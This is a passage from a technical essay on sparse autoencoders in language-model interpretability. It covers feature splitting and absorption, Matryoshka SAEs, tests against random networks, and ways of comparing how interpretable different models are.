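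Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the shortcut is to count a latent as novel if its decoder vector has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller SAE. Latents below this threshold did tend to reduce the error.

When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents (43%) were novel. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbors in the smaller SAE have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher on text where this latent fires than on other text, while the larger SAE's is 0.29 higher. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

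Variation between training runs explains only a small part of the 43%, because when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, 94% of the latents had a counterpart. The similarity threshold is a bigger weakness. Leask and colleagues lowered it to 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, and Shi and colleagues point out that any such threshold divides a continuous range of similarities. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact share of novel latents. But some of them improve the smaller SAE, which was measured directly and doesn't depend on the threshold.

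The SAEs in this study were still improving at the largest size. Here are six of the eight that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2:

| Latents | Average active per token | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The first doubling reduced the error by 18% and the last by 6%. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. With n latents, the unexplained share of the variance is about

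$$0.186 + 2.708\, n^{-0.317}$$

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents, 25% for 131,072 and 22% for a million. The constant cannot hold for an unlimited dictionary, since one latent per activation vector would leave no error. At practical sizes, though, each extra latent reduces the error by less and less, and much of the activity remains unexplained.

We cannot infer the number of features from a flattening error curve, because some of the later improvement may come from rare features and some from finer divisions of common ones.

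### Compounds and their parts

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. A set is atomic if none of its units divides into smaller meaningful ones. The novel latents show that small SAEs are incomplete. The largest SAE available may not be canonical either, because its latents may not be atomic.

They illustrate this with Smith's example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. Suppose each color and each shape has its own unit-length direction, perpendicular to the others, so that a blue square is the sum of "blue" and "square". A dictionary with six latents can rebuild every colored shape exactly with two latents active at a time, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active. The larger dictionary lowers a penalty on the number of active latents from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from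 2 to 1.41, so training favors the nine compounds even though the network has six features.

The gap widens quickly with more attributes. Ten colors and ten shapes need 20 simple latents or 100 compound ones. Adding ten sizes and ten textures raises those counts to 40 and 10,000. Every compound latent has a clear description, such as "large rough blue square", so the number of interpretable latents could rise 250-fold without the network representing anything new.

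The compounds do have a disadvantage on new data. If the training data contained no blue triangles, the six simple latents could still rebuild one exactly, but the larger dictionary would have no latent for it and could not rebuild it exactly from the other eight. Researchers could use held-out combinations like this to test whether a dictionary has found parts or compounds.

Leask and colleagues looked for compounds in a real SAE by training a second SAE on its decoder vectors. They call the second SAE a meta-SAE, and its latents meta-latents. Their main meta-SAE used 2,304 meta-latents to rebuild the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE, with about four active for each vector. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for rugby included meta-latents for sports,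 Ireland and words that start with R.

In one test of these breakdowns, a language model read the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and tried to pick out that latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough. A more informative test compared the meta-latents with the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. The two sets were similar, and replacing the meta-latents with their closest matches from the ordinary SAE made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Many latents in the large dictionary thus look like combinations of latents from a small one.

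This is good evidence that the large SAE's latents are not atomic as directions, but weaker evidence about the network. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, and its sparsity constraint influences which parts it finds. Shi and colleagues note that it also uses only the decoder vectors, without testing activations or interventions. GPT-2 might still have a dedicated feature for Einstein that overlaps with "German" and "scientist" because all three make similar words more likely. A better test would be to remove the "German" part of the Einstein direction and check whether the model loses only Einstein's nationality.

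### General latents with exceptions

A general latent can also remain in a larger dictionary but stop firing on some examples of its feature, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. In an SAE with about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 fires on words that start with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to forms of "short", fires there instead.

They then checked whether latent 1085 had taken over the spelling information. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to find the direction for "starts with S". The decoder vector of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of the value for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 on "short", so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Switching latent 1085 off greatly reduced the model's preference for the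 correct first letter, but had no significant effect after they removed the probe direction from the latent.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with only four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. They then made the second feature occur only when the first did. The first latent stopped activating whenever the second feature was present, and the second latent now pointed along the sum of the two features.

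This change happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. In their example, the first feature is present on 25% of inputs and the second on 5%. With one correct latent for each, the average L1 penalty is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. After absorption, the first latent fires on only 20% of inputs, and on the other 5% the second latent needs an activation of 1.41 to reconstruct both features. The average penalty falls to 0.20 + 0.07 = 0.27, with reconstruction still perfect. The same happens in the nested French-and-dog layer, where the "French" latent stops firing on French texts that mention a dog.

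Absorption is easy to miss because an analyst who reads only the texts on which latent 6510 fires will find nothing wrong. Chanin and colleagues found it in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it became more common with larger dictionaries and sparser activity. They concluded that adjusting dictionary size or sparsity would not solve the problem. Their measurements in language models cover only first letters, depend on thresholds they chose by inspection, and do not work in Gemma's last layers. They believe their method underestimates absorption, though Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how often it detects absorption that isn't there.

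### What the training objective does to hierarchies

Dorrell's conditions for an optimal dictionary, from June 2026, explain both splitting and absorption. One of them compares two latents. Let a and b be the activations of two latents, b̄ the average of b, and θ the angle between their decoder vectors. If the dictionary is optimal, then

$$\min_{a=0}\left(\frac{b}{\bar b}-1\right) \;\le\; -\cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{a=0}\left(\frac{b}{\bar b}-1\right)$$

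where the minimum and maximum cover only inputs on which the first latent is inactive. The same must hold with the two latents swapped.

The formula shows why independent sparse features pass. Suppose b is 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 otherwise, whether or not the first latent is active. The expression then ranges from −1 to 19, which allows any angle.

Now suppose the first latent detects dogs and the second detects labradors. Every labrador is a dog, so b is 0 and both limits are −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, which means the two latents must have the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain separate latents for "dog" and "labrador".

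A larger dictionary can replace a "dog" latent with one latent for each breed, which is called feature splitting. Or it can keep a "labrador" latent and change the "dog" latent to mean "any dog except a labrador", which is called absorption. In both cases, the latents no longer fire together. Dorrell treats absorption as a special case of splitting.

So splitting is not evidence that a network has a hierarchy or that it lacks one. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues, who drew points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions. The data had two underlying features and no finer structure, but a randomly built dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

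Dorrell also argues that splitting stops once every direction in the data has its own latent, except for points so close to the dictionary's offset that rebuilding them is not worth the penalty. Until then, adding latents helps, because if an input activates two latents with different directions, one latent pointing straight at that input can rebuild it with less total activity.

With the offset at zero, the colored shapes would end up with nine latents, and the French-and-dog layer with three. A language model produces a different activation vector for almost every passage, so the limit on its number of latents would probably depend more on the amount and variety of text than on anything we would call features.

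Continued growth is therefore no longer evidence against the hidden-feature view, but nobody can find the number of features by enlarging an ordinary SAE until its features stop splitting. Finding that number requires a different objective or a reason to stop at a particular size.

### Splitting as a change of resolution

Bricken and colleagues proposed that a large enough SAE might find a set of "true features". On this account, a smaller SAE describes the same structure more coarsely, so a latent can be a useful summary even if it combines several features.

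Stitching supports part of this. Related latents point in similar directions across dictionary sizes, and Leask and colleagues could move gradually from one SAE to the next by adding novel latents and swapping related groups. But some latents in the larger SAE resemble several unrelated latents in the smaller one, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square", so the sizes do not form a simple hierarchy. Paulo and Belrose's finding that larger dictionaries overlap less between training runs is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger dictionary only adds detail.

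*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. Its experiments used networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on three small logic tasks that put a known limit on the number of meaningful features. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With an L1 penalty weight of at least 0.1, the estimated number of features leveled off as the dictionary grew, although a weight of 10 suppressed the features entirely. With a weight of 0.01, the estimate kept rising across all the sizes tested.

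This shows that the number of features can level off when the penalty is suitable, at least over this range. The researchers could tell that the plateau was sensible because they knew the tasks. In a language model, different penalties might produce plateaus at different heights, and nobody has an independent count to compare them with.

### Keeping several levels at once

Bussmann and colleagues respond by changing the objective. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, orders its latents in the same way as the dictionaries of Wang and colleagues. The lists that have to rebuild the activation vector on their own are the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. The main part of the loss adds up the five errors:

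$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. If an early "punctuation" latent went silent on commas because a later latent handled them, the small dictionaries would rebuild commas badly and the loss would rise.

In a model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the corresponding latent for female words no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a latent for female names that also fired on "Lily".

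On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs at an average of 40 active latents per token, using tests based on first letters:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The two designs had similar automated interpretability scores despite a tenfold difference in absorption. Researchers often use this kind of score to compare dictionaries.

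Bussmann and colleagues conclude that splitting and absorption result from a shortsighted training objective and are not fundamental limits of SAEs. Dorrell's theory supports their explanation, and their absorption results are impressive. The drawbacks of their method are modest: about 50% more training time and slightly worse reconstruction.

But the new objective has its own bias. A small dictionary can reduce its error by merging features that often occur together, which researchers call hedging. In the nested French-and-dog layer, suppose that 20% of texts are French without a dog and 5% are French with a dog. If a single latent has to rebuild both kinds as well as possible, with no offset or sparsity penalty, its best direction is tilted about 13 degrees from "French" towards "dog". The objective similarly favours merging in the first dictionary of a Matryoshka SAE whenever that dictionary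 has fewer latents than the layer has features. In Bussmann and colleagues' artificial example, the Matryoshka SAE still recovered the true hierarchy with only small errors.

The analyst also chooses the number of levels and their sizes. Shi and colleagues object that the nesting builds in a hierarchy, so finding one in the dictionary does not show that the model uses it. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the design also does not guarantee that the same useful latents will appear in other training runs or at other sparsity levels. Matryoshka SAEs are better for studying general and specific concepts together, but the analyst has to choose five sizes instead of one, and the method does not establish where the feature count should stop.

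### Latents spread along a curve

A larger dictionary can miss features because it assigns too many latents to others. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) studied this for features that form curves or surfaces, such as the circle of months. They treat training as allocating latents among features, with more frequent features weighted more heavily.

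If every feature is either on or off, one latent per feature is enough, and the best dictionary of a given size covers the most common features. But an SAE trained on points around a circle can keep lowering its loss by dividing the circle into shorter arcs, each with its own latent. Another latent for a common circular feature may then reduce the total loss more than the first latent for a rare feature.

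Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss from a feature with n latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE with N latents covers grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents cover only five times as many features. The effect can be far stronger when a curved feature, or manifold, is very common. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made the most frequent feature a manifold and all the others simple. An SAE with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, because the other 97 million latents all went to the manifold.

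Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, and the best argument against it comes from their own experiments. When the points also varied in distance from the center, as they would if a feature could be weak or strong, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents at about twice the feature's number of dimensions. For a circle, that is about four latents, one for each direction along two axes. They consider points that vary in distance more realistic. They also found few groups of nearly parallel latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, whereas dividing a curve finely should produce many.

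Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs spread curved concepts over more latents than the concepts have dimensions, which suggests the opposite. But Shi and colleagues report that those experiments covered five SAE designs and only two dictionary sizes relative to the layer, so the experiments can't show whether the number of extra latents keeps growing with the dictionary. Training much larger dictionaries on the same layer and counting how many of the new latents represent dates, colors and other known curved concepts would help settle this.

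## Whether the scores tell a trained network from a random one

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a score that measures learned features should fall when a researcher applies the same method to such a network. The researcher changes only the weights and keeps the architecture, the text, the SAE settings, the explainer and the scorer the same. If the score does not change, a high score on the trained network is not evidence that training produced the features. Training may still have produced them, because the score could be missing a real difference between the two networks.

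Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) ran this control on their one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. According to their result, as quoted in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, many latents in the model with random weights fired on a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary pieces of code or LaTeX, and the researchers could make little sense of them. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone, but later tests on larger models gave this conclusion less support.

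### Description scores on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared five versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

| Version | Token vectors | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| trained | trained | trained |
| step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
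| randomized with embeddings | random, with the trained mean and variance | random, with the trained mean and variance |
| randomized without embeddings | trained | random, with the trained mean and variance |
| noise control | new noise each time a token occurs | trained |

The TopK SAEs were trained on the residual stream, with 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as the stream has dimensions. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, then graded the descriptions by fuzzing.

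In the largest model, the results for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower, which fits Bricken and colleagues' result, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar. Heap and colleagues tried training the SAEs on ten times as much text for two of the models, and the pattern did not change.

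The noise control scored near chance, which confirms that the scorer doesn't give a high score to just any description. No information about the text enters that network, so a description has nothing to match. But the scores were also insensitive to reconstruction quality. On Pythia 1B, Heap and colleagues trained additional SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. These rebuilt the activations clearly worse, yet their descriptions scored about as well.

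### What the average hides

One measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Let $p_v$ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token v, counted over its strongest examples. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

A latent that fires only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8 ≈ 2.1. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which covers 3.5 million latents in five models, likewise reports that single-token latents are concentrated in layer 0.

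The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. The trained models differed in having latents that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. In the random models, the more tokens a latent fired on, the worse its description scored.

This explains much of the overlap in average scores. A commenter in the forum thread points out that single-token latents are the easiest to describe, since "activates on this token" is a simple rule for a language model to apply. Even so, the explainer sometimes missed the rule. One latent in a random model fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the explainer described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A more informative score would measure how much a description improves on a list of the latent's tokens.

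Other measures do separate trained from random networks, but they don't measure the quality of descriptions. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) jointly trained SAEs on a component's inputs and outputs, penalizing connections between the two sets of latents. They could make these connections sparser in trained language models than in randomized ones, which suggests that the models learn sparse computation.

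*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares dictionaries trained in the same way on the small model SmolLM2-135M and on a random copy of it. It measures how unevenly the decoder vectors cover the activation space. At all ten layers, the trained model's dictionary was more uneven, while the random copy's stayed within 0.7% of the minimum.

Searching for particular concepts also distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than averaging free descriptions does. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for 175 concepts in the raw dimensions of three language models. Detection scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for random copies, where guessing would give 0.5. No concept reached the threshold of 0.75 in two of the random copies, but 11 did in the third. The paper attributes the random copies' above-chance scores to similarities between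 token vectors that survive the random layers.

### Structure from the text or from the layers

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why SAEs work on random networks. The input may already have sparse structure that random layers preserve, or random layers may create such structure themselves.

The argument for preservation is simple when a layer only multiplies by a matrix. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of feature values and D holds their directions. A random matrix W turns it into

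$$Wx = (WD)z$$

W changes the features' directions but not their values. In the French-and-dog example, let W send French to (2, −1) and dogs to (1, 1). A French text that mentions a dog then maps to their sum, (3, 0). An SAE can still learn one latent for each concept, even though W is arbitrary.

Text has this kind of sparse structure before any training, because each position contains exactly one token out of about 50,000. The structure remains when the token vectors are random, as long as each token keeps the same vector. This would explain why single-token latents are so common in random networks, and why there is nothing to describe in the noise control, which breaks the link between token and vector.

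To test the other explanation, Heap and colleagues generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at once, and passed both this data and Gaussian noise, which has no sparse features, through a small random MLP. SAEs needed far less activity to rebuild the sparse data than the noise before the MLP, but the difference was small afterward, so the MLP's outputs looked fairly sparse with either input. Word vectors also became easier to rebuild sparsely after passing through a random MLP. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in random transformers.

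If random layers mainly preserve structure, a high score mostly reflects the text and how the tokenizer splits it. In the formula, S would depend mostly on the sample X. Someone who believes in hidden features can accept this and still hold that the latents are real, since even a random transformer represents which token it has read. But training did not add those features. If random layers instead create the structure, the score partly reflects the architecture.

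Neither explanation supports pluralism, because a description of the text could be as unique as a description of the network. Heap and colleagues also note that preserving or amplifying sparse structure is itself a basic computation, which an SAE might describe faithfully. A score can therefore be true of a network without being evidence of what the network learned.

### Stability on a random GPT-2

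Agreement between training runs is a better way to detect a random network. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on a randomly initialized GPT-2, using the settings from their main experiment. The share of latents that reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs collapsed across a wide range of similarity thresholds, whereas a large stable group remained on the trained GPT-2. But latents from the random network could get high detection scores, so an analyst who looked only at descriptions might not have noticed the difference.

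This collapse in stability needs explaining, because if a random network preserves a separate direction for each token, we might expect every run to find those directions. The runs may have differed because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 latents, so each run had to combine or leave out tokens and could do so differently. Heap and colleagues' largest SAEs had several times more latents than tokens. Repeating the stability test with SAEs of that size would show whether the collapse depends on the shortage of latents.

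Latents can also recur for reasons that have little to do with learned combinations of features. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) applies two controls to a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collider experiments. With random weights, only 0.1 to 4.8% of latents recurred across seeds, although the SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well as the trained network's SAEs did, or better. The other control used the trained network's activations but shuffled each of the 128 coordinates separately across particles, which preserves the range of values in each coordinate but destroys the relations between coordinates. Up to 32% of latents recurred, because latents that follow a single coordinate are easy to find again. Stability should therefore be compared with this control as well as with a random network.

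### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Another control keeps the trained network and makes part of the dictionary random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted ones:

- a frozen decoder, whose vectors keep their random starting directions;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose vectors can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions;
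- a frozen encoder, where the directions that determine when latents fire stay random and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The idea for the soft-frozen version came from observing an ordinary SAE during training. After 5% of training, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its decoder vectors had barely moved.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. Besides explained variance, the researchers measured probing accuracy, which is how well the best single latent identifies a concept such as positive sentiment. They also tested causal editing, for example by moving latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active latents:

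| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Descriptions scored 0.90 on average for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current tests cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

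The near-match in description scores is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores measure how well descriptions predict when latents fire, and the soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder. Its decoder can also learn a good deal within the constraint. For example, a vector made of 0.8 times its random starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular feature direction satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

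The frozen encoder is the better test of descriptions, and the difference there is large, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. That is still a lot for random firing directions, and it fits the earlier findings that random directions often have coherent top examples. With three seeds per setting, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, but in only 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Probing and editing are therefore weak tests for telling learned dictionaries from partly random ones. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance.

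Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at once. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7 to 9%, almost all of them common ones. The test is hard, since by the k log(n/k) rule even a search given the right directions needs roughly 100 dimensions. But recovery was possible when all features were equally common, and TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance in that setting but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. Good reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found the right features.

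Learned dictionaries clearly beat random ones on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses latents to match corresponding entries, for example between biomedical vocabularies, and gives rare latents more weight. Each entry scores 1 if the correct match ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on. On the biomedical tasks, the SAE beat a random dictionary of the same width by 0.10 to 0.13 on average, and the random dictionary did worse than the original activations. The comparison was slightly uneven because 11% of the random latents never fired on the sample used to set their threshold. Still, a task like this seems to be a better test of a dictionary than an average description score.

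### The dead salmon and the choice of alternative

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis tested many small regions of its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some that seemed to respond. With 10,000 regions and a 5% error rate, about 500 would pass by chance.

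*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the story to argue that an explanation of a network is a statistical estimate. Researchers should test it against an explicit alternative, such as the same architecture with random weights, and report how uncertain it is. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score on the trained network and $T_1$ to $T_B$ the scores on B random ones. The p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

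If three of 100 random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101 ≈ 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get below 0.05, but only if none scores as high as the trained one. With one random network, the p-value can't be lower than 1/2. The SmolLM2 comparison had only one random copy, so it can't show how much random networks differ from each other.

The paper applies the test to linear classifiers that read information from a network's activations. On film reviews, classifiers at every layer of the language model BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none was significantly better than classifiers on 100 random versions of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only classifiers on the middle layers beat those on the random networks. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already available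 from the token vectors. Correcting for multiple tests would not fix this, because the classifiers really do beat guessing and lose their advantage only when compared with classifiers on a random network.

The choice of baseline determines what the test can show. In an experiment on Pythia 160M, researchers predicted the coordinates of places from their names. They kept the trained token vectors and randomized only the later blocks, to isolate what those blocks add. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance. With random blocks, this fell to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained blocks did significantly better than the random ones. If the researchers had randomized all the weights, they would have credited the trained blocks with information that was already in the token vectors. Researchers can also compare against partly trained networks or shuffled labels, or rotate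 the activations to test whether a result depends on the axes.

For an SAE, reporting uncertainty could mean publishing several dictionaries, trained with different seeds and texts, along with the latents they share.

### Why beating a random network is not enough

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting false discoveries of this kind "a low bar". Scoring better than random networks rules out the possibility that the method would have given the same result without training, but it does not rule out rival explanations of the trained network. These can be numerous, as the many circuits that fit one small XOR network show. If training had produced the nested French-and-dog layer, both of its rival dictionaries could score better than every random network, and the p-values would not help an analyst choose between them.

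A latent can also score higher than the control and still describe something the network does not use. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, gives the example of a network with two inputs, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve in the data. The network never uses the relation between them, but the curve is still visible in its activations. If training makes x and y more prominent in a layer, an SAE may find the curve more easily there than in a random network. To learn whether the network uses a latent, researchers have to change the latent's value and check whether later layers respond as the description predicts.

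## Whether one model can be called more interpretable than another

A random network is a useful baseline for a single model. Researchers also want to compare trained models with each other, for instance to see whether models become easier or harder to interpret as they grow.

In the score S(N; ℓ, D, X, E, T, τ), comparing two models should change only N. But D can't stay the same, because the models have different numbers of neurons, and an SAE trained on one doesn't fit the other. Analysts can only keep the same rule for choosing D, such as "read the neurons" or "train an SAE with 16,384 latents". They also need a normalization, which puts networks of different sizes on one scale. For example, they could use the number of interpretable units or the fraction of units that are interpretable.

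A ranking of models A and B is about the models only if it survives reasonable changes to these choices. If r stands for one combination of rule and normalization, this means that

$$S_r(A) > S_r(B) \quad \text{for every reasonable } r$$

People can disagree about which choices are reasonable. Some pairs of models may also fail this test, so there may be no complete ranking.

### Keeping only the strongest neurons

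Researchers can compare models without using descriptions, which avoids the choice of explainer and scorer. One method is to keep the most strongly activated neurons in each layer for each token, set the rest to zero and measure how much the model's loss rises.

Tigges and colleagues used this test to show that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B relies little on weak activations. The model is a mixture of experts, which replaces each MLP layer with many smaller MLPs (the experts) and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons per layer, and keeping only the strongest 320, or 7.8%, raised the loss by the 2.9% mentioned earlier.

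In a follow-up on November 28, 2026, inneratom-ai fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within it. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole MLP layer, and six were mixtures of experts. These are the results for the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, with totals worked out from the other two columns:

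| Model | Neurons in total | Share needed per token | Number needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | about 37,000 | 37.9% | about 14,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B | about 1.33 million | 21.5% | about 286,000 |

The total number of neurons grew 36-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the share that matters much for any given token fell to 0.57 of its starting value. The smaller share is a reason to call larger models cleaner. But an analyst who wants to account for one prediction has about 20 times as many neurons to read (36 × 0.57 ≈ 20.5), which is a reason to call larger models harder to interpret.

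More generally, suppose the share of neurons needed falls with the total number of neurons M as $M^{-a}$. The number needed then grows as $M^{1-a}$, so whenever a is between 0 and 1, a larger model needs a smaller share of its neurons but a larger number of them. For the two Gemma models, a is about 0.16.

The number can also be normalized in other ways. The smaller model has 18 layers and the larger one 62, so the number needed per layer rises about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600, but the number per million parameters falls from about 52 to 11.

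The share fell and the number rose with size in all four dense families that inneratom-ai tested. Each trend is therefore fairly robust within its own normalization, although the size of the increase varied a great deal:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
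| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Size is a poor guide between families. The 2-billion-parameter Granite model needs more neurons than the OLMo model with 7 billion.

The analyst also chooses the loss budget. A budget of 2.9% is stricter for a better model, since it allows the loss to rise by 0.087 from 3.0 but only by 0.058 from 2.0. The analyst could instead let the larger model get worse until its loss matches the smaller model's. The larger model would then need fewer neurons than under the 2.9% budget, perhaps fewer than the smaller model, which would reverse the claim that larger models are harder to interpret.

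Even the choice of "strongest" activations depends on a convention. In a gated MLP, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, only one of which passes through the nonlinearity. Doubling the other number and halving the neuron's outgoing weights doubles the activation without changing the function the network computes. If the test ranks raw activations, this can change which neurons it keeps. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector would remove the problem. This correction could matter when comparing models that different companies trained in different ways.

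As with small circuits, a model that needs few neurons can still be hard to interpret.

### How much of the selectivity comes from the router

In mixture-of-experts models, the share of neurons kept also depends on which experts are counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts that the router chooses, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. inneratom-ai reports that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule once the shared expert is included. A shared expert with 512 neurons per layer gives this figure, since (320 + 512)/(4,096 + 512) ≈ 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the loss budget. The share for the same model and loss budget can therefore be 7.8%, 12% or 18%. It would be much smaller if the experts that the router did not choose were also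 counted.

The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. Suppose a neuron responds to all punctuation, but the router sends mostly closing brackets to that neuron's expert. Nearly all of the neuron's strongest activations will then fall on closing brackets, and it will look like a bracket detector.

inneratom-ai checked for this in two mixture-of-experts models. Neurons in the experts looked unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. inneratom-ai then grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for sorting similar vectors into clusters, instead of with the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent cleanness in these models comes from sorting the tokens. This may not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which inneratom-ai has not yet checked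 and where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

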